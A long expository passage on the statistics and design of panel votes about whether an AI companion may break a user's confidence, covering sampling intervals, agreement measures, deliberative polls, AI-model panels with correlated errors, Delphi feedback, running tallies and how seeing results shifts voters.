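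For a small panel, a good choice is the interval that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. It includes every level of public support from which the panel's result lies no more than *z* standard errors away. For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. If a share *p* of *n* voters is in favour, its two ends are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*).

With *p* = 0.64 and *n* = 25, the interval runs from 44.5% to 79.8%. It contains 50%, the survey's 54% and two thirds, so the panel's vote alone can't establish that a majority of the public supports the proposal. The more familiar formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives a similar range here but is unreliable when *p* is near 0 or 1. After a 25–0 vote, it would put public support at exactly 100%, while Wilson's interval runs from 87% to 100%.

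The survey's own Wilson interval is 50.9% to 57.1%. Combining the two intervals gives a gap of about −10 to +26 points, so the panel may be far more favourable to telling than the public, or somewhat less.

All of this assumes the panel is a random sample. If the developer picked 25 people it knew, the interval accounts for chance variation but not for selection bias, which may be much larger.

### How often a random panel would reach the public's decision

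Suppose 54% of the public supports the proposal and the organisers draw 25 people at random. The probability that *k* of them support it is C(25, *k*) × 0.54^*k* × 0.46^(25 − *k*), where C(25, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from 25. Adding up the probabilities for *k* = 13 to 25 gives a 66% chance of a majority on the panel. Adding them up for *k* = 17 to 25 gives an 11% chance of at least two thirds. The chance of 16 or more supporters is 21%, so the actual panel's result is not surprising.

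Whether the panel and the public reach the same *decision* depends on the threshold as well as on their opinions:

| Votes needed, of 25 | Panel (64%) | Survey (54%) | Chance that a random panel matches the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (simple majority) | Passes | Passes | 66% |
| 15 (60%) | Passes | Fails | 65% |
| 17 (two thirds) | Fails | Fails | 89% |
| 25 (unanimity) | Fails | Fails | Almost 100% |

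Each person's views are the same in every row. Under unanimity, nearly any panel agrees with nearly any public because both reject nearly every proposal. If a developer reports that "our panel and the public agreed on 95% of proposals", readers therefore learn little unless it also gives the threshold and the level of support in each group.

Under simple majority, a random panel needs about 420 people to have a 95% chance of reaching the same decision as a public that splits 54 to 46. A panel of 25 does better when the public is less divided, and has an 85% chance of agreeing with the majority when the split is 60 to 40. Its mistakes are most common on close questions, where they matter less because either decision satisfies a similar number of people.

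### Comparing votes on many proposals

One proposal shows little about whether a panel is a good guide to public opinion. Suppose the panel and the survey vote on 20 proposals about the companion, with these results:

| | Survey passes | Survey rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Panel passes | 12 | 3 |
| Panel rejects | 2 | 3 |

They reach the same decision on 15 of the 20, or 75%. But the panel passes 75% of proposals and the survey 70%, so they would often coincide even if their decisions were unrelated. Both would pass a proposal 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5% of the time and both would reject it 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5% of the time, which makes 60% agreement by chance. *Cohen's kappa*, the usual correction, is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the two groups achieve:

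κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.75 − 0.60) ÷ 0.40 ≈ 0.38.

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When almost every proposal passes, kappa can be low even though agreement is high. If the panel and the public each reject one of 20 proposals, but not the same one, they agree on 18 and kappa is slightly negative. That is a low score for 18 shared decisions, but it reflects the fact that the panel's vote would not have helped anyone find the proposal the public rejects.

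A *rank correlation* compares the order in which two groups would put the options and ignores the threshold. Kendall's version takes the share of pairs of options that the groups put in the same order and subtracts the share that they put in opposite orders. Suppose the panel's order is telling, asking, warning, urging, silence, as in the Borda count, and the public's is asking, telling, urging, warning, silence. The groups agree on eight of the ten pairs, so the correlation is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, even though they have different winners.

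A panel can also rank proposals in the same order as the public but pass different ones. If support on the panel were always ten percentage points higher than in the survey, the rank correlation would be 1, yet under simple majority the panel would pass every proposal with between 40% and 50% public support. A developer could use such a panel to decide which changes to consider first, but should not let it decide which to adopt.

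When the same 25 people vote on 20 proposals, the results are not 20 independent tests, because a panel that happens to contain too many cautious people will lean the same way on most of the proposals. Adding a second panel drawn from the same public is therefore more informative than asking the first panel another 20 questions.

### Reweighting the panel

People with a long-term illness hold eight of the panel's 25 seats, or 32%. Suppose they are 20% of the population. *Reweighting* corrects the mismatch by taking the support within each group and multiplying it by that group's share of the population:

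0.20 × 2/8 + 0.80 × 14/17 = 0.05 + 0.66 = 0.71.

Reweighted support is about 71%, so a proposal that fell short of a two-thirds threshold with 16 votes would now pass. Equivalently, each member with a long-term illness gets 0.20/0.32 = 0.625 of a vote, and each of the others gets 0.80/0.68 ≈ 1.18 votes.

That result is fragile. If one of the 14 supporters without a long-term illness had voted no, reweighted support would have been 66.2%, just short of two thirds. The interval around the 71% runs from roughly 51% to 85%, slightly wider than a panel of 25 with equal weights would give. Reweighted support reaches two thirds only if people with a long-term illness make up less than about 27% of the public.

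Reweighting here also moves the panel further from the survey, widening the gap from ten points to 17, because the panel has too many of the people most opposed to telling. Its mix of healthy and ill members therefore can't explain why it is more favourable than the public. Chance could still explain the gap, since its interval, roughly −4 to +32 points, includes zero. So could a difference that the organisers didn't record, such as greater trust in technology among people who volunteer for panels. Reweighting can correct only for characteristics that organisers know for both the panel and the population, and it assumes that eight panel members with a long-term illness resemble the millions of other people who have one. The survey may need reweighting for the same reasons.

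The argument from stakes, discussed earlier, favoured giving the eight members more than one vote each, and a weight above 2.75 defeated the proposal. Reweighting instead gives each of them about half the weight of any other member. These approaches are compatible because reweighting estimates what the whole public would say, while stake-based weights reflect a view about whose say should count. If the organisers filled a third of the panel with people who have a long-term illness because the decision affects them most, reweighting undoes that choice. The reweighted result is then useful for comparison with the survey but shouldn't replace the panel's own result.

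### Why a real gap can arise

If the gap is too large to be chance, the panel's members may have differed from the survey's respondents at the start, known things the respondents didn't, or changed their minds in discussion. Organisers can separate the first cause from the other two by having the panel vote privately when it convenes and again at the end. Suppose the panel had first split 13 to 12 in favour. Its support was then 52%, two points below the survey, and rose by 12 points during the meeting, so the choice of members explains little of the final gap. Organisers can separate the effects of the briefing and the discussion by sending the panel's briefing to a random half of the survey's respondents. If support in that half rose to 62%, the briefing would account for most of the panel's shift, but if it stayed at 54%, the discussion probably caused the shift.

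If the gap comes from who was chosen for the panel, it weakens any claim that the panel speaks for the public. If it comes from information the panel received, it may be a reason to give the survey less weight, but only if that information is accurate and relevant to the decision. For instance, the panel might have learned that users usually restart their medicine after a call to their contact. Survey respondents may also have relevant experience that the panel lacks. A survey of 1,000 may include dozens of people who have confided in an AI companion, while a panel of 25 may include none.

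### Deliberative polls

Gaps due to discussion are the hardest to judge. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the *deliberative poll*, which measures people's opinions before and after they discuss an issue. Organisers survey a random sample of the public and invite its members to meet, often for a weekend. Participants get balanced briefing papers, talk in small moderated groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and then answer the original questionnaire again in private. Fishkin proposed the method in 1988 and held the first such poll, on crime, in Manchester in 1994. Meta commissioned one about AI chatbots in 2023, with participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States.

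Fishkin notes that one vote among millions hardly matters, so most people have little reason to study an issue. An ordinary poll may therefore collect opinions that people make up as they answer. He argues that because a deliberative poll begins with a random sample, its final result represents what the whole public would think if it had a good chance to consider the issue. On this view, a large gap between panel and survey is a reason to trust the panel. In deliberative polls that Texas electricity companies held in the late 1990s, for example, the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%.

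Critics doubt that the change comes from better reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has collected evidence that groups of like-minded people tend to become more extreme, partly because they mostly hear arguments for the side they already favour. The political theorist Lynn Sanders argues that confident, educated and high-status speakers get more attention regardless of how good their arguments are. Fishkin's design addresses some of these problems with random groups, trained moderators and a private final vote instead of a verdict the group must agree on. This probably reduces the pressure to conform, but a moderator can't make people equally persuasive.

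The philosopher Cristina Lafont raises a different objection, which would apply even if the discussion were perfect. Once participants have deliberated, they no longer resemble the public, which hasn't deliberated. If their decision binds everyone, the majority outside the panel must defer to conclusions without having heard the reasons for them. Selecting the panel at random doesn't help, because a person who disagrees with it gains nothing from learning that someone of her age and income was on it.

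Lafont seems right that a deliberative result has no authority over people who still disagree after hearing the case for it. But the result also implies that others would change their minds if they considered the same arguments, and organisers can test that prediction. They could give the panel's briefing and its strongest arguments on both sides to a fresh random sample. If support for telling rises there too, the gap between the panel's vote and the original survey is a reason to doubt the survey. If it doesn't, something other than the arguments may have moved the 25 panel members, and the developer should be slow to act on their vote.

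### OpenAI's comparison with its Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares public judgments with the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All could read English, and OpenAI let them explain their choices in their own language.

Participants ranked four possible responses to each of up to 20 contested prompts, as in CoVal, which later used the same prompts. Three of the responses covered a range of opinions on how best to answer, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. OpenAI didn't ask participants to read the Spec. A reasoning model, the Model Spec Ranker, then ranked the same four responses according to the Spec.

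Participants agreed with GPT-5 Thinking's rankings about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and honesty about uncertainty, but lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

If the 80% counts pairs of responses that a participant and the ranker put in the same order, chance alone would give 50%, and 80% would correspond to a rank correlation of 0.6. That is clear agreement, but well short of a public endorsement of four fifths of the document. It would be useful to compare the 80% with how often participants agree with one another, since no single ranking can match people who disagree. OpenAI also notes that the ranker's earlier training included data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. Where the Spec is vague, the ranker may have favored responses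 that people tend to like, which would raise the agreement rate.

The company turned disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted amendments and kept those that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted amendments, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed a concern for users who hint at suicide, which the automated method missed.

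The proposals then went to internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the exercise, gives the wording of one adopted change. The Spec had allowed "general" persuasive political content, and the new text allows political content for a broad or unspecified audience, regardless of the politician, party or campaign it concerns. It still bans exploiting the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. OpenAI did not adopt two popular proposals. Many participants wanted the models to write political content tailored to particular audiences, which OpenAI declined because of the risk of large-scale individualised targeting. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed with the aim but deferred the change until it had better safeguards.

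These refusals are an example of a gap caused by different information. Participants compared answers to one prompt at a time and didn't have to consider what happens when a system writes a million tailored messages. The reviewers did consider it, which is a reasonable basis for overruling a survey. But they also had an interest in the outcome, and no participant heard their reasons or voted again. OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't check the final proposals with participants. It could have found out whether the public still disagreed by explaining the targeting risk to a few hundred of them and asking again.

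The exercise also had no voting threshold. OpenAI's reviewers decided which changes to adopt, and the company expected to adopt fewer changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy. This favored the existing rules, as a supermajority requirement would, but nobody had fixed in advance by how much.

### Panels of AI models

A developer could also put the proposal to a panel of AI models, which can vote on thousands of cases overnight, and compare the panel's vote with a human vote. The usual sampling calculations then fail, because they assume that voters judge independently and the models do not.

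Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The right answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people, so the test compared a panel's decisions with a wider vote. The panel matched the human majority on 72.0% of items, and the best single model matched it on 71.8%. If nine models with the same error rates had made their mistakes independently, their majority would have been right about 94% of the time.

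The models mostly failed on the same items. Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes with a formula from the statistician Leslie Kish. For *k* voters whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, it is

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With *k* = 9 and *r* = 0.391, the nine votes are worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models of the same kind cannot raise this above 1/*r*, or about 2.6. A panel of 25 models with this correlation would be worth about 2.4 votes, so a developer would learn little more from its 16–9 result than from asking two or three of the models. By the same measure, human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes across three sets of items. Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the models differed from the human majority on 9% of the items on which all nine agreed. Giving the more accurate models more weight, or combining votes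 in other established ways, recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

Models learn from much of the same text and are trained in similar ways, so the same phrase is likely to mislead many of them at once. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer code and common misconceptions. Repeated votes by one model were nearly identical, with a median correlation of 1.00. Openly available models from different families still had correlations near 0.6 (on a different scale from Kohli's). After adjusting for ability and subject, Li and Hai found no clear evidence that models from the same family shared more errors than models from different families, so using models from several companies may not help much.

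Li and Hai also show that shared errors keep a majority vote's error rate above a certain level, however many voters are added. In their simplest model, if each voter is right with probability *p* and the correlation is ρ, the error of an infinitely large panel is Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√ρ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *p* = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, that is about 14%, against 20% for a single model and zero under Condorcet's assumptions. Correlation can also change the best threshold. If models tend to approve bad proposals together more than good ones, a unanimous yes can be weaker evidence than a divided one. In tests on new items, allowing for correlation changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases, but it reduced losses much less than allowing for how serious each of the two kinds of error is.

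Those tasks have accepted answers. On moral questions, the natural comparison is with what people choose, and discussion among the models seems to move them further from those choices. In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues gave five models 1,000 dilemmas modelled on the Moral Machine, the website about self-driving cars. The models voted separately, then debated for up to five rounds. For each attribute, such as being human or being young, the researchers measured how far it changed the chance of being spared and compared that with the human data. The average distance from the human figures was 0.209 for the first votes and 0.315 after debate. The models were unanimous on 36% of dilemmas before debate and 95% after. A model that began in the minority had about 27 times the odds of changing its vote, and longer messages were more persuasive.

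The clearest case was the choice between sparing humans and sparing animals. The average of the five models' first votes was only 0.03 from the human figure, although one model always spared the humans and another barely favoured them. After debate, all five spared the humans nearly every time, more often than people did, and the distance grew to 0.37. On age and gender, where the models had disagreed more, debate brought them slightly closer to people.

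Debate may not explain all of the difference. The human figures and the models' first votes are shares of individual choices, while the later figure comes from one decision per dilemma, and combining votes into a single decision exaggerates majorities even without debate. If five models each independently spared the humans in 80% of cases, a simple majority of them would do so in 94%. If 80% of the public voted to spare the humans in every dilemma, a majority vote would spare them every time. A fairer test would compare the debated decisions with a majority of the models' first votes. Todorov and colleagues also point out that the people on the website never deliberated, and do not claim that the models' later decisions were morally worse.

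In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) avoid that problem by comparing each model's ratings alone with its ratings in a group. They had two or three copies of the same model discuss dilemmas for six rounds, and each copy rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable it was to harm someone for a greater benefit to others. When the dilemma involved harming a person directly, all six models became more accepting of the harm in groups, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Discussion raised the odds of a more approving rating by about 80%. Ratings did not change significantly when the harm was indirect.

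Human groups shift in the same direction, but apparently for a different reason. In research cited by Keshmirian and colleagues, people in groups became more sensitive to consequences without becoming less attached to moral rules. Among the models, GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a rule when that had the best results, while QwQ favoured the best outcome whether or not that meant breaking a rule. So if a panel of models and a panel of people agree on one proposal, that is weak evidence that they will agree on the next.

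The companion proposal also involves breaking a rule, the promise of secrecy, to protect someone's health. Models that discuss it may shift towards revealing the secret without a reason that a human voter would accept. A developer using these models to forecast the public's vote should count the votes they cast separately before discussion, and check such votes against human votes on other proposals before relying on them for this one.

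## Showing the results to voters

Suppose the companion proposal needed two thirds of the panel's votes, and the count has just come in at 16 to 9. The organisers could publish either of these notices, and both would be true:

- *Notice A*: "Rejected: two thirds not reached."
- *Notice B*: "64 per cent in favour, 25 per cent among those with a long-term illness."

A panel member who reads notice A learns the decision and the rule. She can work out that at most 16 members voted for the proposal, but not that a majority did, and "rejected" may well suggest that most voted against it. If she reads notice B instead, she learns that most of the panel wanted the change and that most members with a long-term illness didn't. She doesn't learn whether the proposal passed, and if she is used to simple majority she will probably assume it did. If she already knows that it failed, notice B may wrongly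 suggest that the members with a long-term illness had a special power to block it. The two-thirds rule counts the nine votes against regardless of who cast them.

Neither notice mentions what the companion will now do, or that the proposal fell one vote short. A fuller notice could read: "The companion will continue to keep users' confidences. Sixteen of 25 members voted to let it tell the emergency contact, but the change needed 17 votes. Two of the eight members with a long-term illness and 14 of the other 17 voted for it."

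### What to show

| What organisers show | What a voter can infer | What may mislead her |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | Which behaviour applies from now on | A result that turned on one vote looks the same as a landslide |
| Vote shares | How divided the panel was | 64% looks like a win unless the threshold stands next to it |
| The split by group | Where the opposition comes from | Another way of grouping the same voters may show no split |
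| Voters' certainty | Whether people might still change their minds | A certain voter need not be right, or have much at stake |
| Reasons | What would have to change to win opponents over | Someone chose and shortened them |

For small groups, counts are less misleading than percentages, since "25 per cent" doesn't show that the group has only eight members. Publishing a small group's result can also reveal how individuals voted, as it would have here if all eight had voted against the proposal.

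An average can hide as much about voters' certainty as about their votes. If the 16 supporters rate their certainty at 5 out of 10 and the nine opponents at 9, the panel's average is 6.4, which describes neither side. Separate averages would show the opponents that the other side may be open to persuasion. Organisers should also distinguish voters' certainty from a survey's margin of error, which measures sampling error.

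Members' reasons for their votes are the hardest item to show fairly. Giving each side equal space makes a 24–1 vote look like an even dispute, but giving space in proportion to votes may obscure an objection that only one member thought of. Organisers may also handle the comments carelessly. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, a review of studies that poll experts in rounds, notes that researchers often don't analyse free-text answers systematically.

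### Who sees the results, when, and whether they vote again

Organisers can show results to the panel, the public or only the developer. If only the developer sees how each group voted, it can draft its next proposal to win over just the members it needs, and the panel has no way to notice. If the results show how each member voted, anyone who sees them knows whom to lobby.

The effect of showing results also depends on when voters see them. If the panel sees the survey's 54% before it votes, its result can't be fairly compared with the survey's. Members who see results between rounds can reconsider. Showing results after the final vote can't affect that vote, but it can affect whether people accept it and how they vote on the next proposal.

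A second vote also changes how members treat the first. If only the second counts, members can use the first to bargain. Four supporters who want a milder text could vote no in the first round, making the count 12 to 13, and return to yes once the drafters have softened it. Members have little reason to take care over the second vote if only the first counts. Organisers should announce beforehand which vote decides and publish both counts afterwards. Readers who see only a final count of 18–7 may think opinion is settled, even if the count was 16–9 an hour earlier.

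### Delphi's anonymous rounds

The *Delphi method*, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed for questioning experts, includes feedback to participants. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) describes its three features. People answer individually, usually by questionnaire, and nobody learns who gave which answer, which helps to keep the most talkative members from swaying the result. The organisers run several rounds and report the group's earlier answers back to it, usually as summary statistics. The group's final opinion is a statistic, such as the median, so members never have to agree on a text.

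In the companion example, each member might privately rate the proposal from 1 to 9. If the 16 supporters all gave it 8 and the nine opponents all gave it 2, the organisers could report a median of 8, which hides the opposition, or a mean of 5.8, which wrongly suggests that most members are lukewarm. The lower and upper quartiles, 2 and 8, show the two camps but not who is in them.

*The COMET Handbook*, a guide for researchers who use Delphi to agree on what medical trials should measure, warns that pooled feedback hides differences between groups such as patients and clinicians. *A Core Outcome Set for Family-Centered Care in Neonatal Intensive Care Settings* addressed this by showing participants, before each new round, how many people had scored an item 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9, along with one mean score for parents and former patients and another for professionals. The same display for the companion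 would show means of 3.5 for members with a long-term illness and 6.9 for the others.

It is less clear whether such detail changes anyone's ratings. *Three nested RCTs of dual or single stakeholder feedback within Delphi surveys* (Brookes, Macefield and colleagues, 2015) found that showing people both groups' ratings, rather than only their own group's, made no difference to how many ratings they changed, but *The CONSENSUS study* cites a trial in which it did. *The Delphi Method, IV* (Dalkey, Brown and Cochran, 1970) tested feedback with two groups answering 20 general-knowledge questions. Answers were no more accurate with individual percentiles than with the median and quartiles, but adding a relevant fact produced a statistically significant improvement. If a companion panel has room for one more item, a figure on how often users restart their medicine after a call is probably more useful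 than another statistic about the votes.

Answers in a Delphi exercise usually converge over successive rounds, and organisers can easily present this as growing agreement on the truth. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, called the conventional method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. On a moral question, nobody can check the converged answer against a known correct one, so organisers should keep showing the spread of first-round answers.

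### The Moral Machine, Polis and a roundtable of AI models

After judging 13 dilemmas about self-driving cars, a visitor to the Moral Machine sees which character she spared most often, which she sacrificed most often, and how much each of nine considerations, such as age or obeying the law, seemed to matter to her compared with the average visitor. This shows her roughly where her views are unusual. But 13 choices leave very few for each consideration, so one hard case can make her seem to dislike the elderly. The average includes only people who chose to visit the website, and if they form two camps, it may match hardly anyone's view. No decision depends on the results page, which limits the harm these flaws can do.

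Polis shows its map of opinion groups while voting is still going on. Participants can find their own position and look up the statements that characterise each group. Unlike vote shares, the map shows which opinions go together. But it reduces votes on many statements to two dimensions, so two people who appear side by side may disagree about the statement that matters most to them. The map also changes as votes arrive, so early and late participants see different versions while voting. Organisers can turn it off so that everyone votes without it.

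Opper runs a public "AI Roundtable" in which language models debate a question and vote. On one page, six models choose a principle for an AI system that must allocate a scarce life-saving resource, either to five strangers or to one person who matters to millions. Five models vote to follow rules that humans declared in advance, even if the outcome is worse. One votes for the person with the greatest downstream impact. The page labels this 5–1 result "Supermajority".

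Five of six is 83%, enough for a threshold of two thirds or three quarters, but the page gives no threshold, and its closing line uses "majority" for the same result. The label describes the size of the vote after the fact and doesn't show that the result met a rule. Judging by the models' replies, the first round was 4–1–1, which was already two thirds.

The page is better at showing how the vote moved. It marks the model that changed its vote, Qwen 3.5, and prints its explanation, which attributes the change to an argument by Claude Opus 4.6. The Delphi method would have removed Claude's name. The page also includes the dissenter's full reasoning, so readers can judge the objection. The tally cuts the winning option off at "even if the outco", so anyone who reads only the tally misses the words "is worse". The 5–1 count does not represent five independent endorsements, because the models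 read one another's arguments and tend to share errors anyway.

### What running totals do to a vote

Suppose the 25-member panel votes online over a week and the website shows the current count beside the words "17 needed". A member casts the deciding vote only if exactly 16 of the other 24 are in favour. Without a running total, a member who thinks each of the others will support the proposal with probability 0.64 would put her chance of casting the deciding vote at about 16%. With a running total, the last voter knows whether her vote can change the result. It can at 16–8, but not at 17–7 or 15–9.

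At 16–8, she can ask for something in return for her vote, and the others can put pressure on her. If they know who hasn't voted yet, the final count also reveals her choice. Showing the count can also lower turnout. Once nine members have voted no, the proposal can't reach 17, and supporters who haven't voted may not bother. The panel's 16–9 vote could then end 10–9. The proposal would fail either way, but anyone who read the final count as a measure of opinion would put support at 53% instead of 64%.

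*Strategic Vote Timing in Online Elections With Public Tallies* (Yaish, Abramova and Böhme, 2024) models the choice of when to vote. The smallest version has three voters: a committed supporter, a committed opponent and a swing voter, who joins whichever side is ahead and picks at random if the sides are level. Voting takes effort or money for the two committed voters, who can vote early, late or not at all. If the swing voter always votes late, they do best to vote early, because a 1–0 lead wins the swing voter's vote. If the swing voter may already have voted, waiting becomes more attractive, because a committed voter can see whether her vote still matters before she spends anything on it. The model has equilibria in which both committed voters wait until the last moment, and others in which they mix early and late voting. A voter who sees support for her side must also guess whether it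 came from a swing voter. If it did, her committed allies may not have voted yet, and she can leave the voting to them.

Yaish and colleagues summarise evidence for the assumption that some people follow the leader, drawn from elections in France and Brazil and from online scheduling polls. Delay can itself be harmful. They consider online organisations whose members vote on changes to shared financial software. An urgent security fix may have to wait for the vote, and some of these organisations extend the deadline when votes arrive late.

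Their model uses simple majority, so the option with more votes is on course to win. Under a two-thirds rule, a proposal with 60% support has more votes than the default but is on course to lose. A swing voter who sees "12 for, 8 against" might join the supporters, while one who sees "failing: 60% support, 67% required" might join the opponents. The wording of a running total can therefore influence a supermajority vote, even if every number shown is correct.

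With more than two options, running totals also give people a reason to abandon their favourite. A member who wants the companion to urge the user to call her doctor, but sees that this option has no chance, might switch to having it ask for permission. Peru's election in April 2026 provided an unusual test. Voting materials failed to reach 13 polling places in Lima, so about 55,000 registered electors had to vote a day late, after the first national estimates had come out. *Information and voting* (Gallardo, Velarde and Gutarra, 2026) compares these places with similar ones that voted on time. Where voting was delayed, the vote for Jorge Nieto, a presidential candidate close to a place in the runoff, was higher by 11.2% of the registered electorate, while the combined vote for parties outside the leading seven was lower by 9.9%. This is consistent with voters moving to candidates who could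 still win. However, the delay changed more than what voters knew, and it may partly explain why abstention was 5.8 percentage points higher.

### Secrecy until the close, or openness throughout

*Design of Distributed Voting Systems* (2017) gives the usual reason for keeping partial results secret, which is that people should vote for what they prefer and not react to the count so far. In the 2014 European elections, the European Commission warned countries not to publish their results until every member state had counted its ballots. The paper's electronic system enforces this secrecy with cryptography. It shuffles and decrypts the ballots only after voting ends, and only the election's trustees can reconstruct the decryption key.

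The case for showing running totals is that they save people the trouble of voting when the result is settled, let them notice a suspicious jump in the count, and help them coordinate. In a scheduling poll, for example, people should adapt to one another's answers. Openness also treats voters equally. A developer that can watch a tally hidden from the panel knows when to send a reminder and to whom, so secrecy is fair only if nobody can see the tally. Peru's electoral authority urged people not to spread polls and quick counts before the delayed vote, but the estimates were already public and the official count continued to appear.

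When a panel votes on whether an AI companion may break a confidence, the stronger case is for keeping the final ballot sealed and showing the full counts afterwards. Members don't need to see votes as they come in, as they might when choosing a convenient time to meet. They can learn from one another's reasons in an anonymous practice round, which doesn't reward whoever votes last.

### Whether explanations help losers accept a result

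Publishing the ballots and the voting rule may not satisfy those who lost. *Characterizing Necessary Losers to Explain Tournaments Solutions* (Contet, Grandi and Mengin, 2026) cites research that distinguishes opening the whole process to view from giving people reasons for the decision, and that finds the first is not enough to create trust. The paper proposes explaining why an option lost by presenting the smallest set of facts that guarantees it could not have won.

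Copeland's rule picks the option with the most head-to-head wins. The five companion behaviours make ten contests, but a member who wanted *asking* needs only the four that *telling* won to see why *asking* lost. *Asking* lost one of those four, so it can have at most three wins, which she can check in a minute. The paper works out how short such explanations can be under six voting rules. Whether they persuade people is a separate question.

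*Justifying Social-Choice Mechanism Outcome for Improving Participant Satisfaction* (Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus, 2022) tested whether explaining a voting result makes voters more satisfied with it and more willing to accept it. Each of the 465 participants took the role of one of 29 voters ranking three brands of cereal, and their bonus depended on how high the winner stood in their assigned ranking. The winner was never their first choice. Participants saw either no explanation, reasons that other people had written and selected, or reasons that software had generated, and then rated their satisfaction and acceptance from 1 to 5. The software checked six measures, such as first places, last places and head-to-head results, and kept those on which the winner came first.

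Explanations raised satisfaction and acceptance when the winner was the participant's last choice. Explanations from the software worked about as well as those from humans, and did more to reduce the share of people who thought another brand should have won. But the experiment used two of its sets of ballots twice, with a different winner each time, and the software could generate a reason for either winner. Such explanations can therefore make people more content with whichever result the organisers announce.

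Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, also showed people the other voters. Their 181 US participants voted on three workplace policies, such as a minimum wage of $30 an hour, and every decision went against them. About half first explored a display that arranged earlier interviewees by their predicted support for the policy. They read and heard at least three interviewees, with low, middle and high predicted support, describe their experiences. An AI system had also interviewed some participants for 45 minutes a week before.

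| Effect of the display, in standard deviations | Without an earlier interview | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the decision | +0.71 | +0.18 |
| Sense of having learned about the topic | +0.93 | +0.21 |

Among people without an interview, understanding of the decision also rose by 0.77 standard deviations, and willingness to abide by it rose by 0.34 (90% interval 0.04 to 0.64). Support for the policies barely changed, so people trusted the decision more without coming to agree with it. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewed participants had invested more and so took losing harder, which should concern anyone planning to show results to a panel that has deliberated for a weekend. The display combined vote shares, life stories and questions for reflection, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

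To put every participant on the losing side, the researchers fixed the decision in advance and then chose which interviewees to show so that average support matched it. Organisers must not select interviewees this way. Trust in the majority rose even though the researchers had assembled it, so a high trust score is not evidence that a procedure was fair.

The companion vote would be harder to explain than any of these, because under a two-thirds rule the majority would lose. Telling has more votes than silence on every measure that Suryanarayana and colleagues use, so their software could not generate a justification for the result. The organisers would have to explain why the rule requires 17 votes, for instance because users confided under a promise. The 16 people who voted for telling could reasonably reply that they had already weighed that promise.

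## How seeing the results changes voters' opinions

Suppose the panel holds a practice vote on the companion, sees the count of 16 to 9, and then votes again with a two-thirds threshold. If one opponent changes sides and no supporter does, the proposal passes. Nobody has offered a new argument between the votes, so the companion's behaviour would depend on how one person reacted to the practice count.

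### An experiment with 135 everyday dilemmas

Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, tested how people react to such numbers. They took 135 dilemmas from a forum on the website Reddit where people describe a personal conflict and other users judge whether they were at fault. One poster, for example, had not told a partner about being a millionaire. The experiment had 2,159 participants, who each read two dilemmas, judged whether the poster was at fault, and rated their confidence on a four-point scale. What they saw next depended on a random assignment:

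- *Division of opinion*: the percentages of Reddit users who agreed and disagreed with the participant's verdict.
- *Certainty*: the percentage of users on each side who sounded certain.
- *Both* of these.
- *Neither*: a control group chose a topic label for the dilemma instead.

Everyone then gave a verdict and a confidence rating again. The percentages came from 54,827 verdicts on the forum, and participants saw none of the users' arguments.

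Chen and colleagues call a judgment *weakened* if the participant changed her verdict or kept it with less confidence, and *strengthened* if she kept it with more confidence. Only a changed verdict would alter a vote count, so the table lists changed verdicts separately from lowered confidence.

| What participants saw | Weakened | Changed verdict | Kept verdict, less confident | Strengthened, if confidence could still rise |
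|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (control) | 5.3% | 3.2% | 2.1% | 8.6% |
| Certainty | 10.6% | 6.6% | 4.0% | 25.6% |
| Division of opinion | 15.9% | 8.9% | 7.0% | 25.9% |
| Both | 12.1% | 5.2% | 6.9% | 20.9% |

Seeing how opinion was divided tripled the rate at which participants weakened their judgments, but in almost half of these cases they only became less confident. Verdict changes rose from 3.2% to 8.9%, or about one extra change in every 18 judgments. More than nine in ten participants kept their verdict, but the companion proposal is only one vote short, so even a small effect could change the result.

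Participants who saw the division of opinion weakened their judgments more often when most Reddit users disagreed with them (27.3% of judgments) than when most agreed (7.9%). Where confidence could still rise, it did so more often for majority judgments (35.1%) than for minority ones (14.4%).

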